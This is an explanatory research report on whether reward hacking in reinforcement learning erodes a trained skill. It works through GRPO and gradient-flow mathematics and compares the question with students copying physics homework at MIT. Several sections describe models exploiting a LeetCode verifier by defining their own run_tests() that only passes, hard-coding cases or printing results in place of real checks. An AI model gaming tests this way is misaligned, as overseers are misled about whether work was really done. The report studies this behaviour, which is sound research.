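# Does reward hacking during reinforcement learning erode the skill being trained?

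## What is being asked, and how it can be measured

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and making behaviour that scored well more likely. Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring, called a loophole, without doing the intended task. The behaviour that uses the loophole is called an exploit.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on medium and hard problems from the practice site LeetCode. One problem asks for the median of two sorted lists of numbers. The prompt says that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()". It doesn't say that the model can write this function itself, but it can. If the response defines its own run_tests(), that definition replaces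 the real one and the real tests never run. A response can therefore contain a wrong median function and a run_tests() containing only the word "pass", and still get the full reward of 3.5 points, 3 for correctness and 0.5 for code that compiles.

Qwen3-4B hardly ever did this before training. *Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier post by the same three researchers, reports a 0.09% rate of exploits and attempted exploits. After training on the loophole, the model exploited it in several ways. Some responses checked only a few hard-coded cases, some printed the results where a real test would have raised an error, and some contained wrong test cases that matched the model's own wrong solution.

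Suppose a model is trained to program better but ends up overwriting the tests nearly every time. It may now be worse at programming than it was at the start, or no better, or it may be able to program well but not do so when there is an easier way to get the reward. Which of these is true determines whether to discard the model, train it for longer, or just fix the tests. This situation is not unusual. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, collected the views of 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build training tasks, and robustness against reward hacking consistently came up as the most important mark of a good task.

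### Training against a verifier

The LeetCode case uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model makes several attempts, called rollouts, at each prompt. A verifier, an automatic check such as a set of unit tests, scores each rollout, and the training algorithm uses the scores to adjust the model's weights.

Wong and colleagues used a common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), with 16 rollouts per problem. GRPO compares the rewards of rollouts on the same problem, then makes the above-average rollouts more likely and the below-average ones less likely. If all 16 get the same score, none is above or below average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. This is why several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3% of the time.

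When the model cannot solve a problem, all 16 rollouts ordinarily fail and it learns nothing from them. But if the problem has a loophole and one rollout happens to overwrite the tests, that rollout is the only one in the group scored as a success, and the update moves the model towards it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty verifiers, points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including what it accepts by mistake.

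The proxy reward is the score used in training, and the true reward is the score that a perfect judge of the intended task would give. The fake median solution gets full proxy reward for correctness but no true reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) also uses the hacked share, which is the fraction of rewarded rollouts that are exploits. If the verifier accepts every correct rollout and a fraction $p$ of all rollouts, and the hacked share is $q$, then the fraction of all rollouts that are correct is $p(1-q)$. Training pushes $p$ up, but the reward contains no information about $q$.

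The onset of hacking is the training step at which exploits become dominant, but researchers set the threshold differently. Wong and colleagues count a run as hacking once exploiting responses outnumber correct ones, or once correctness drops below half the untrained model's rate. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, date the onset from when the model's reward exceeds that of a model trained on the same task without the loophole. Onset steps reported in different papers may therefore not be comparable.

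### Hacking is a fact about behaviour

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It concerns policies, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation (for a language model, the probabilities with which it produces its possible responses). Write $J(\pi)$ for the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if, among the policies under consideration, there are two, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

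$$J_{proxy}(\pi) < J_{proxy}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{true}(\pi) > J_{true}(\pi').$$

In words, it is possible to move from one policy to another so that the proxy goes up and the true reward goes down.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen, no change of policy can raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning just the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. They proved that over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant. Almost any real verifier is hackable in this sense, so hackability alone predicts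 little about a particular training run.

The definition also leaves out ability. A robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic loses a point of true reward, but it may be just as able to clean a kitchen as before. A rival definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also leaves out ability. It counts a policy as reward hacking when training on a proxy that correlates with the true reward leaves the true reward below that of some base policy, such as typical human driving. This gives a useful before-and-after standard, but only for what the policy does. Wang, Joshi and colleagues apply the idea to single responses, counting a response as a hack if it earns the reward while the loophole exists and fails once they remove it. None of these definitions measures what the model could do if the exploit stopped earning reward.

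### Four things that can happen to the skill

Finding out whether reward hacking has eroded the skill requires a separate measurement. This is usually held-out performance (the success rate on tasks not used in training) in a closed-loophole test, where the exploit earns nothing. How to interpret the result depends on what it is compared with.

Erosion means the skill is lower after training than before. To detect it, researchers can give the model the same test before and after training, with the loophole closed both times.

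Forgone learning, where the skill ends below that of a clean-trained control (the same model trained on the same tasks with the loophole removed), is easier to miss. A model can improve during a hacked run and still learn much less than it would have without the loophole. A before-and-after test would record only the improvement, so measuring forgone learning requires training the control too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained two copies of a model from the o3-mini family, one with a weak grader that missed changes to the unit tests and one with a stricter grader. The first copy ended up trying to hack about 80% of the time and the second almost never. They made the pair to study deception, but the same design suits the study of skill. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement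 Learning* (2026) reports scores from such a design. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, a model trained with an unbiased grader scored 47.4, while one whose grader had a planted bias towards self-praise scored 36.1. The 11.3-point gap is all forgone learning if the model started at or below 36.1, but if it started higher, part of the gap is erosion.

Masking occurs when a model has the skill but exploits a loophole, or tries to, instead of using it. Researchers can test for this by comparing the same trained model with the loophole open and with it closed. If the model produces correct solutions much more often once the exploit stops working, it already had the skill. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) separate the two conditions by measuring how often the model hacks when it can rewrite the tests and how often it solves the task when it cannot.

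A model with a strong habit of exploiting the loophole may keep writing fake test functions after the loophole is closed, since it isn't told of the change. Those functions no longer affect the score, and the model may not seriously attempt a solution alongside them. It may also hack and solve the problem in the same response, and Wong and colleagues have a category for responses that do this. The closed-loophole score is therefore closer to a lower bound on the skill than to a measure of it. A better estimate requires getting the model to attempt the task honestly, for example by changing the prompt or retraining it a little.

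Research on forgetting gives some reason to think that a model can lose performance without losing the underlying knowledge. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng and colleagues (2025) taught a model one task and then a second, and accuracy on the first fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 training steps. After they retrained the model for one pass on half of the old data, its performance on the other half recovered. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that recall of old facts collapsed, then partly returned while the model trained only on new facts. They conclude that accuracy at a single point in training is not enough to show whether knowledge was erased or only hidden. Both studies are about facts after finetuning. Retraining on one invented person's birthplace cannot teach the model another's,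 so recovery on the untouched half shows that the knowledge had survived. The same test is less reliable for a skill such as programming, because retraining on some programming problems may well teach the model to program. If a change of prompt restores performance, that is safer evidence that the skill survived, because the model has had no further training.

It is also a mistake to infer a capacity from a single success. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against this, and against ruling out a capacity after a single failure, using cognitive science's distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion.

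Finally, exploit and skill may grow together. Detecting this requires tests with the loophole closed at several points during training, along with the hacked share at each point. A single test at the end isn't enough, because a skill that improved steadily can finish with the same score as one that improved until hacking began and then declined. A clean-trained control is still useful, because the skill can grow alongside the exploit but more slowly than it would have without it.

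### An invented example

The figures below are made-up success rates on held-out problems. The two columns show two possible outcomes of the same training run.

| | Ending A | Ending B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% |
| Clean-trained control | 35% | 35% |
| Loophole-trained, loophole closed | 24% | 15% |
| Loophole-trained, brought to attempt the task honestly | not measured | 33% |

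In ending A, the model finished 4 points above its starting level, so the skill did not erode. It finished 11 points below the control, and that gap is forgone learning.

Ending B looks much worse at first. The closed-loophole score is 5 points below the starting level, which looks like erosion, and 20 points below the control. But the same model solves 33% when it can be brought to try. The erosion disappears, 18 of the 20 missing points are masking, and only 2 are forgone learning. Without the last row, anyone would have reported that reward hacking had damaged the model. (By the same reasoning, an honest-attempt test might shrink the 11 points in ending A. They are forgone learning on the assumption that the model was already trying.)

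### Why the loophole has to be closed

Many training runs allow an easier measurement. Researchers who know the right answers can track the true reward during training, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) does for hacking and non-hacking models. In Skalse and colleagues' typical picture of reward hacking, true reward rises for a while and then drops, while the proxy keeps climbing. The drop does not necessarily mean that the model has lost skill.

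Suppose, again with invented numbers, that late in training the verifier accepts 90 rollouts out of 100 and that 80 of those 90 are exploits. The true success rate is 10%, half of the 20% the model started with. The 80 exploits don't show how many problems the model could have solved, because a response that only replaces the tests contains no real attempt to judge. The model might be unable to solve more than 10% of the problems, which would be erosion, or it might be able to solve 24% or 35%, and the record would look the same. A fall in true reward with the loophole open shows that behaviour has changed, but it doesn't distinguish between erosion, forgone learning and masking, which all change behaviour in that direction. True reward can fall even while the skill grows, if the exploit spreads faster.

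Once a response has overwritten the tests, a correct solution earns no extra reward, so a model could stop solving problems while keeping its full ability to solve them. Towards the end of some runs in *Steering RL Training*, responses that both overwrote the tests and solved the problem gave way to responses that only overwrote the tests. The post describes the model as "un-learning to give a correct response at all". That may be right, but the same shift could occur without any loss of ability. The relevant measure of skill is the post's separate test of performance on problems without the loophole.

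### Two rival hypotheses

One view is that exploits crowd out learning. On this view, when a rollout earns its reward by a trick, training reinforces the trick and the model learns nothing about programming from that problem. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe reward hacking in roughly these terms, as getting the reward without learning the intended behaviour. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) reports two reasoning tasks on which training accuracy rose sharply while test accuracy stalled or fluctuated, and attributes the gap to the model exploiting loopholes rather than learning to solve the tasks without them. The view fits with a premise of Wang, Joshi and colleagues that exploiting a loophole is often easier than solving the task.

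The other view is that exploits depend on the skill being trained. In Wu and Tang's runs, the models tried to rewrite the tests from the first steps, but mostly failed because their own solutions could not pass the tests they wrote. They then made mostly honest attempts for a while, before going back to rewriting the tests and succeeding by replacing real checks with print statements. Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts improved the models' understanding of what a passable output looks like, and so made the later exploit possible.

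If exploits crowd out learning, the closed-loophole score should flatten or fall around the onset of hacking, and the gap with the clean-trained control should widen as the hacked share grows, even after allowing for masking. If exploits instead depend on the skill, models that are better at the task should also be better at exploiting it, and a model whose skill has eroded far enough should start to fail at the exploit too.

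## What the mathematics of reward-driven training predicts

We can use the mathematics of training updates to partly answer whether exploits crowd out learning or depend on it.

### A single GRPO update

Take 16 rollouts on one LeetCode problem: 3 real solutions, 1 response that overwrites the tests, and 12 failures. The verifier accepts 4 of the 16. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage, the weight with which the update makes that rollout more likely (or less likely, if the advantage is negative). With $n^+$ accepted and $n^-$ rejected rollouts, as Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, write it out,

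$$A^+ = \sqrt{n^-/n^+}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{n^+/n^-}.$$

Each of the three solutions therefore gets $\sqrt{12/4} = +1.73$, and so does the exploit. Each failure gets $-0.58$. Wang, Basu and colleagues were worried about lucky guesses, which get the same weight as answers the model reached by reasoning. On a four-option question, lucky guesses make up about 4 rollouts in 16. An exploit also gets the same weight, but it works far more reliably than a guess.

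The weight also depends on what else is in the group:

| Accepted rollouts out of 16 | Advantage of each accepted rollout | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

An exploit gets its largest weight, 3.87, when the other 15 rollouts on a problem all fail, and these are the problems the model most needs to learn. Late in a hacked run, 15 rollouts may overwrite the tests while one makes an honest attempt and fails. The honest attempt then gets a weight of −3.87.

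*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives GRPO from the general theory of policy gradients and shows that when the reward comes only at the end, every token in a rollout gets the same credit. So if a response contains a wrong median function but earns a high reward with a fake run_tests(), the update makes the wrong function more likely too. If an honest attempt gets a low reward because of one bug, the update makes its correct lines less likely along with the bug. This is one way hacking might damage a skill, though the arithmetic doesn't show how much.

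When all 16 rollouts get the reward, every advantage is zero, whether the 16 were solutions or exploits. Groups with identical rewards are common even in ordinary training. *EP-GRPO* (2026), a proposal for modifying the algorithm, reports them in 58.77% of the steps of a standard run on mathematics problems with groups of 8, rising from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. In a hacked run, an exploit that works on every problem would make nearly all groups identical. The reward would then have nothing more to teach, and the model would be left with whatever skill it had when the exploit took over. That is forgone learning. It is not erosion, because an update of zero doesn't remove anything. (Many runs also penalise drift away from a reference model, usually the starting one, and that penalty keeps acting when the reward doesn't.)

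### When reward rises and correctness falls

A single update says little about where hundreds of them lead. Moya and colleagues study this with gradient flow, an idealised form of training that takes infinitely small steps in exactly the direction that raises average reward fastest. They sort responses into correct ones, hacks (which the verifier accepts although they are wrong) and rejected ones. The rate of correct responses, $p(1-q)$ for an acceptance rate $p$ and a hacked share $q$, changes at

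$$(1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q,$$

where a dot means the rate of change during training. The part with $\dot p$ is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses, and the part with $\dot q$ is the correctness lost because more of the accepted responses are hacks. Their Proposition 3.1 is that training produces reward hacking in Skalse and colleagues' sense, with reward going up and correctness going down, exactly when the loss exceeds the gain at some moment.

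The hacked share of accepted responses can therefore grow even as correct responses become more common. Suppose the acceptance rate rises from 60% to 70%. If the hacked share rises from 30% to 35%, correct responses rise from 42% to 45.5% of all responses. If the hacked share rises from 30% to 50%, correct responses fall from 42% to 35%.

Proposition 3.2 gives the condition for the hacked share to grow at all. Write $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ for the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make correct, hacked and rejected responses more likely (formally, the gradients of the logarithms of their probabilities). Let $u = \bar s_H - \bar s_G$, the direction that favours hacks over correct responses, and $v = \bar s_G - \bar s_N$, the direction that favours correct responses over rejected ones. The hacked share then grows exactly when

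$$q\,\|u\|^2 + u^\top v > 0.$$

Moya and colleagues call the term containing $q$ hack bias. It is never negative, and it grows with the hacked share because the reward pushes more strongly towards hacks when they make up more of the rewarded responses.

The other part, correctness-to-hack leakage, can be positive or negative. It is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct ones. For example, if correct LeetCode responses include a self-written test more often than failures do, and exploits always include one, then reinforcing correct responses makes self-written tests more common, including fake ones. If correct responses instead stand out for careful work on the algorithm, which exploits lack, leakage is negative and limits the hacked share.

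The first experiments used a contextual bandit, a simple setting in which a policy sees a prompt, picks one response from a fixed list and immediately gets a reward. Each of the eight prompts had 48 responses, a third of them correct, a third hacks and a third rejected. The policy had four adjustable parameters, shared across prompts. Every run began with an acceptance rate of two thirds. When the initial hacked share was 0.1, acceptance and correctness both improved throughout. At 0.3, correctness improved and then declined while acceptance kept rising. At 0.5, correctness declined throughout the recorded run.

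The condition explains these results quite well. Leakage was −1 at the start of these runs, and hack bias was four times the hacked share, so their sums were −0.6, +0.2 and +1.0 respectively. The tipping point was a hacked share of one quarter. Replacing the policy with a small neural network gave the same three patterns.

A more surprising result comes from changing only the features of the rejected responses while keeping the initial hacked share at 0.3. Correctness began to fall almost immediately with leakage of +1, but rose throughout with leakage of −3. Two runs can therefore start with the same acceptance rate, hacked share and loophole, yet correctness can fall in one and rise in the other because their rejected responses have different features.

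They then trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, with ordinary GRPO. Each prompt gives a rule for replacing the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits, and six digits to replace, so the right answer has 12 digits. The verifier checks only the last two. Each prompt also contains a hint with a wrong beginning and the right final pair, so copying the hint earns the reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers finetuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers with a wrong ending. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, acceptance on test prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%, and the hacked share rose from 56.2% to 97.8%. A second starting mixture gave much the same result, with correctness falling from 31.2% to 0.5%. (Correcting the updates with audits of some responses sent correctness up instead.)

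The fall in correctness is large, but the test prompts also contained the hint. True reward therefore fell while the loophole was open, which would happen whether the skill was masked or eroded. The run had at most 20 updates on 320 responses, which seems few for unlearning digit replacement but plenty for settling on one of two habits that the finetuning had already taught. Only a test without the usable hint could distinguish masking from erosion.

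### One exploit against many solutions

In both versions of the digit task, hacks outnumbered correct responses before reinforcement learning began. In the LeetCode runs, however, exploits and attempted exploits started at 0.09%, which leaves the question of how such rare behavior came to dominate.

In the simplest theory, reward hacking should not erode the skill being trained. The theory considers one prompt and gives each kind of response a logit, a score that the softmax function turns into a probability. Moya and colleagues show, in an appendix example, that the log odds of a hack against a correct response change at a rate of $(1-p)(p_H - p_G)$, where $p_H$ and $p_G$ are the probabilities of the hack and the correct response. Whichever is more probable therefore becomes more so relative to the other. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas,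 Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for a model that mixes several fixed ways of responding. Those that earn less than the maximum reward die out, and among those that earn the maximum, the ones that start out more probable gain probability relative to the rest. So on a single prompt, an exploit that starts at 1% should lose to solutions that start at 20%.

One could instead treat "attempt the problem honestly" as a single type of response that succeeds 20% of the time. An exploit that always works would then be certain to take over. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which analyses GRPO with a noisy verifier, describes the same process in terms of evolutionary game theory, where a type of response spreads when its average score is higher than the population's. But treating honest attempts as a single type assumes that their success rate stays at 20%, and whether it does is the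 question here.

Both versions leave out the fact that a fake run_tests() works on every LeetCode problem, while code that finds a median solves only one. The calculation below illustrates the effect of this difference by extending Moya and colleagues' one-prompt example to many prompts. It is original to this report, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose there are $M$ equally hard problems. Each has its own logit for solving it, and since the problems are identical, all of these have the same value $g$. A single exploit logit $h$ serves all $M$ problems. Failure has a fixed logit of 0. On each problem,

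$$P_{solve} = \frac{e^g}{1+e^g+e^h}, \qquad P_{hack} = \frac{e^h}{1+e^g+e^h},$$

and the average reward is $J = P_{solve} + P_{hack}$. Under gradient flow on $J$, the logits change at

$$\dot g = (1-J)\,\frac{P_{solve}}{M}, \qquad \dot h = (1-J)\,P_{hack}.$$

The $M$ is there because a solution logit affects only one of the $M$ problems over which the reward is averaged, whereas the exploit logit affects all of them. Subtracting gives the change in the log odds of exploit against solution:

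$$\dot h - \dot g = (1-J)\left(P_{hack} - \frac{P_{solve}}{M}\right).$$

Suppose the model starts with $P_{solve} = 0.20$ and $P_{hack} = 0.01$. If $M = 1$, the bracket is $0.01 - 0.20$ and the exploit becomes less likely relative to the solutions. If $M = 100$, the bracket is $0.01 - 0.002$ and the exploit becomes relatively more likely. The break-even point is $M = 20$, the ratio of the two starting probabilities. A run stays on the side of break-even where it starts, because the bracket only becomes more positive as the exploit gains on the solutions. With the 0.09% starting rate from the LeetCode runs and the same 20% solve rate, break-even would be about 220 problems. Harder problems lower the break-even point. At a solve rate of 2% and an exploit rate of 1%, the exploit gains on the solutions with as few as three problems. This fits with Wu and Tang's finding that hacking returns sooner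 when honest reward is scarce.

With $M = 100$, training goes as follows:

| Exploits | Solutions | Success among honest attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 20.0% | 20.2% |
| 4.2% | 22.1% | 23.1% |
| 30.0% | 16.8% | 23.9% |
| 90.0% | 2.4% | 24.0% |

The solve rate rises at first, then starts falling once $P_{hack}^2$ exceeds $P_{solve}(1-P_{solve})/M$, which happens when exploits make up only about 4% of responses. The true reward peaks at 22% and then collapses.

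The solution logit $g$, however, never falls, because $\dot g$ is never negative. The success rate among honest attempts (solutions as a share of solutions plus failures) keeps rising, but ever more slowly. Because $e^{-g} - e^{-h}/M$ stays constant during training, this rate cannot exceed 24.0%, however long the run continues.

In the last row of the table, a model that kept writing fake tests after the loophole was closed would score 2.4%, against 20% before training. All of that apparent erosion is masking. The actual damage is forgone learning, which takes a while to show. When exploits reach 90%, a clean-trained control would be at 25%, barely ahead of the hacked model. After about four times as much training, the control would be at 50% and the hacked model still at 24%. So in this mathematical model the gap opens mostly after the exploit has taken over, and a study that stopped both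 runs soon after onset would find almost none of it.

### What erosion would require

Erosion can't occur in the model above because, unlike in a neural network, no parameter affects both solving and exploiting. An update that favours the exploit therefore can't change a solution logit.

It takes only a small change to let erosion in. Suppose that whatever raises $h$ by one unit also lowers every $g$ by a small amount $c$. Then $g$ changes at

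$$\dot g = (1-J)\left(\frac{P_{solve}}{M} - c\,P_{hack} + c^2 P_{solve}\right),$$

which can be negative. With $M = 100$ and $c = 0.02$, the exploit still takes off, and honest success begins to fall once exploits are a little over half as common as solutions. Whether it ends below its starting level, as erosion requires, depends on $c$ and on how long training lasts. If $c$ is negative, the result is the opposite: $g$ rises *because* the model exploits. The two hypotheses can therefore be read as a disagreement about the sign of $c$. Does practice at faking tests make a model worse at programming, or better?

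The theory of interference between tasks is older than language-model training of this kind. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, analysed a bandit with two tasks and found regions where improvement on one task makes the other stall or get worse. In their smallest example, a single shared parameter is enough. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the success rates on the two tasks, and write $w_k$ for $J_k(1-J_k)$, which is largest when a task succeeds half the time. Then

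$$\dot J_1 = w_1\,(2w_1 - w_2).$$

With the first task at 10% and the second at 50%, this comes to about −0.006, so the weaker task declines while the stronger one improves. Giving each task its own parameters eliminated those regions.

In their setting, the setback is temporary. Once the model has mastered the stronger task, that task stops producing updates and the weaker one slowly starts to improve. A similar recovery from reward hacking seems less likely, because solving and exploiting are rewarded on the same problems. Once the exploit works on every problem, getting better at solving them earns no additional reward.

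There is some evidence of interference in language models. *POPE* (2026) reports that a model learned a hard problem much more slowly when an easy, unrelated problem was added to its training, and slightly faster when the added problem was easy and closely related. None of these problems involved reward hacking, and the unrelated problem slowed learning rather than erasing something already learned. Still, the experiment suggests that the sign of $c$ may vary with how much the exploit has in common with the task.

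Solutions also share skills with one another, which works against the exploit. Solving one programming problem involves reading input, writing loops and handling edge cases, all of which help with the next problem. Improvement on one problem therefore raises $g$ on others, and the model behaves as if there were fewer than $M$ separate problems. If every solution drew on one common skill, the effective $M$ would be 1, and an exploit that started rarer than solutions would lose to them.

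Real tasks may be closer to that end than the number of problems suggests. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), training on a single mathematics problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on the benchmark MATH500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as training on a set of about 1,200 problems that included it. Training with only a term that encourages varied output, and no reward for correct answers, raised the score by 27.4%, so some of the gain probably came from bringing out what the model could already do. Still, the result is hard to explain if the problems have hundreds of separate solution logits.

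### What the equations leave out

Gradient flow uses exact gradients, computed over every possible response, whereas real training uses only sampled responses. An exploit with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of groups of 16 responses, and one with a probability of 0.09% in about 1.4%. A rare exploit begins to grow immediately under gradient flow, but in a real run it may not appear for many steps, and its growth then depends on chance. The many-problem model also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to a lone exploit on a hard problem. Moya and colleagues' digit task shows that reward can also rise while correctness falls under sampled updates, but their growth conditions are exact only for gradient flow.

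They also hold the verifier fixed, whereas developers who notice an exploit can repair the tests during a run. And they assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response. Real tests sometimes do, which can cause erosion in a second way. If the tests in the many-problem model rejected a fifth of correct solutions, a solution would receive an average reward of 0.8. Once exploits had pushed the overall average reward above 0.8, solutions would score below average and $g$ would start to fall, even if solving and exploiting shared no parameters. The fall would be slow because its speed is proportional to $P_{solve}/M$.

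For the skill, the most important limitation is that $p$, $q$ and $P_{solve}$ are probabilities of behaviour, which can differ greatly from ability, as an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues shows. They finetuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer multiple-choice questions in one of two roles. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. They then applied reinforcement learning to A questions only. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, while accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero. The questions under the two labels were the same. Training had made the model always answer as Alice, so it refused B questions that it could answer correctly when they were labelled A. The researchers built this behaviour in on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training,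 but it does show that reinforcement learning can reduce a success rate to zero and leave the ability almost intact.

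## Students who copy: what course records show

A student who copies a homework answer gets the mark without solving the problem. The homework mark is the proxy reward, and the loophole is that the marker, often a program, can't tell where an answer came from. A supervised exam is a closed-loophole test. It is better in one respect than the tests researchers usually have for models, because a student who can solve the problem has a strong reason to do so when a grade depends on it. Masking is therefore unlikely to explain a bad exam result.

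Course records have no control group equivalent to a model trained without reward hacking. Students choose whether to copy, and those who do may be weaker, less interested or slower to start their work than their classmates. Any of these differences could lower their exam scores even if copying did no harm. Experiments that randomly give some students access to answers or AI help avoid this problem, but researchers using course records have to rule out the other explanations one at a time.

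### Copied physics homework at MIT

In *Patterns, correlates, and reduction of homework copying*, Palazzo, Lee and colleagues (2010) studied homework that introductory physics students at MIT submitted through an online system called MasteringPhysics. The data came from mechanics courses in the autumns of 2003 to 2005 and an electricity and magnetism course in spring 2006. The system logged when students opened and finished each problem, and the times they took fell into three clusters. Some students finished in about ten minutes, typically after a mistake and a few hints. Others finished a day or two after opening the problem. The rest got everything right in about a minute. David Pritchard, the physicist who headed the research group, recalled in Science News' *Homework makes the grade* that the first reaction was, "Wow, we must have some geniuses at MIT". The team then noticed that these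 students had answered faster than anyone could read the question.

*MasteringPhysics copiers are more likely to fail 8.01T*, a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, gives figures for how much students were judged to have copied in autumn 2003. About half the class copied less than 10% of their problems, 29% copied between 10 and 30%, 10% copied between 30 and 50%, and 10% copied more than half. On the final exam, this last group scored 1.3 standard deviations below the students who copied least. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the heaviest-copying group did worse than roughly nine in ten of those who copied least.

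The paper's best-known figure is a larger decline, of 2 standard deviations, on exam problems that need an analytic answer (a formula the student has to derive). This figure is an extrapolation to a student who copies every problem. The heavy copiers copied 62% of their problems on average, and scaling their decline of 1.3 standard deviations up to 100% gives about 2.

The decline is also relative to classmates, so it doesn't show that copiers were worse at physics at the end of the term than at the start. If the class average rises from 40 to 70 over a term while a copier goes from 40 to 50, the copier has learned something but fallen far behind. This would be forgone learning, which is the more likely reading of the MIT results because typing in someone else's formula seems unlikely to make a student forget physics.

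Prior ability doesn't explain the gap. Copying correlated weakly or not at all with several measures of initial ability in mathematics or physics, including a test on the first day of the course.

Students who copied problems with algebraic answers also fell behind on exam problems of that kind, but copying was not significantly related to how much they improved between concept tests taken before and after the course. In MIT News' *Homework copying can turn As into Cs, Bs into Ds*, Young-Jin Lee, one of the researchers, argued that this pattern "strongly implies" that copying caused the decline, since the copiers did learn the topics on which they didn't copy. If the cause had been a loss of interest in physics or a terrible term, they should have fallen behind on concepts as well.

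This is a good argument against general disengagement, but it leaves another explanation standing. Students may pick up concepts mostly in class and learn to work through algebra mostly by practising at home. Anyone who missed the practice would then show the same pattern, whether they copied the answers or handed in nothing. So the contrast is evidence that missing the practice matters, but not that copying does any harm beyond the practice it replaces. (The view that exploits crowd out learning needs no more than this.)

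Procrastination is harder to rule out. Two nights before the weekly deadline, students who copied little or nothing had done about half of the assignment, while repetitive copiers, who copied more than 30% of their problems, had done about 15%. According to the paper's summary, as quoted in a teacher's blog post, *MIT Physics Students, and Copying Homework* (2010), a late start was by far the strongest correlate of copying. Copying was also more common among students who cared more about the grade than about learning physics. A late start may lead to copying, and copying to lost practice, in which case copying would still cause the harm. But late starters may also revise late, which would lower their exam scores even if they never copied. Comparing late starters who copied with late starters who did the work themselves would help separate these explanations.

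Copying was also three times as common after the midterm exams as in the first three weeks. Causation could therefore run the other way, because a student who has stopped following the course has more reason to copy. David Palazzo suggested that the early rate was low simply because students needed about three weeks "to establish their networks".

### When MIT made copying harder

Over three years, copying at MIT fell from about 11% of electronic problems to less than 3%. In mechanics, staff had replaced lectures with a studio format that gave students more contact with teachers. According to Pearson's *Methods to prevent cheating* (2024), a guide from the company behind MasteringPhysics, they also showed students how repetitive copiers' test scores had fallen behind. In electricity and magnetism, they changed the software to make copying harder and replaced pass/no record with letter grades.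 Fewer students failed, which Palazzo and colleagues had expected because repetitive copiers were about three times as likely to fail as other students.

A rough calculation shows how much of a fall to expect if copying alone caused the extra failures. In autumn 2003 about a fifth of the class were repetitive copiers. If the other students fail at a rate $f$ and repetitive copiers at $3f$, the class as a whole fails at

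$$0.8f + 0.2 \times 3f = 1.4f.$$

If every repetitive copier stopped, and then failed no more often than other students, the overall failure rate would fall by 29%, from $1.4f$ to $f$, where $f$ is the rate among the other students. A larger fall would need another cause, and smaller classes with more teaching are an obvious candidate. Even a 29% fall might not be due to less copying, because the new format could have reduced failures among students who never copied.

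Part of the drop in copying comes from comparing different courses. In his master's thesis, *Detection, patterns, consequences, and remediation of electronic homework copying* (2006), Palazzo found that copying within mechanics fell by about 40% between autumn 2003 and autumn 2005, which would bring 11% down to between 6 and 7%. The rest of the drop came in electricity and magnetism, the second course in the required sequence. Heavy copiers were the most likely to have failed mechanics, and students who had just failed it were presumably less likely to be in the second course.

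So the course changes are weaker evidence about learning than the exam scores. They do show that copying changes with a course's format and grading, which makes it less plausible that copying is simply a fixed trait of certain students.

### Can researchers tell who copied?

The MIT results depend on treating very fast answers as copied. *The benefits of completing homework for students with different aptitudes* (2013), which used data from the same software, notes that students can work through a problem on paper before opening it. The method would mistake their honest work for copying, and it would also miss copiers who leave a problem open for ten minutes before answering. In an anonymous survey, MIT students admitted to about a third less copying than was estimated from the logs. Some may have been reluctant to admit it, or the method may have flagged some honest work.

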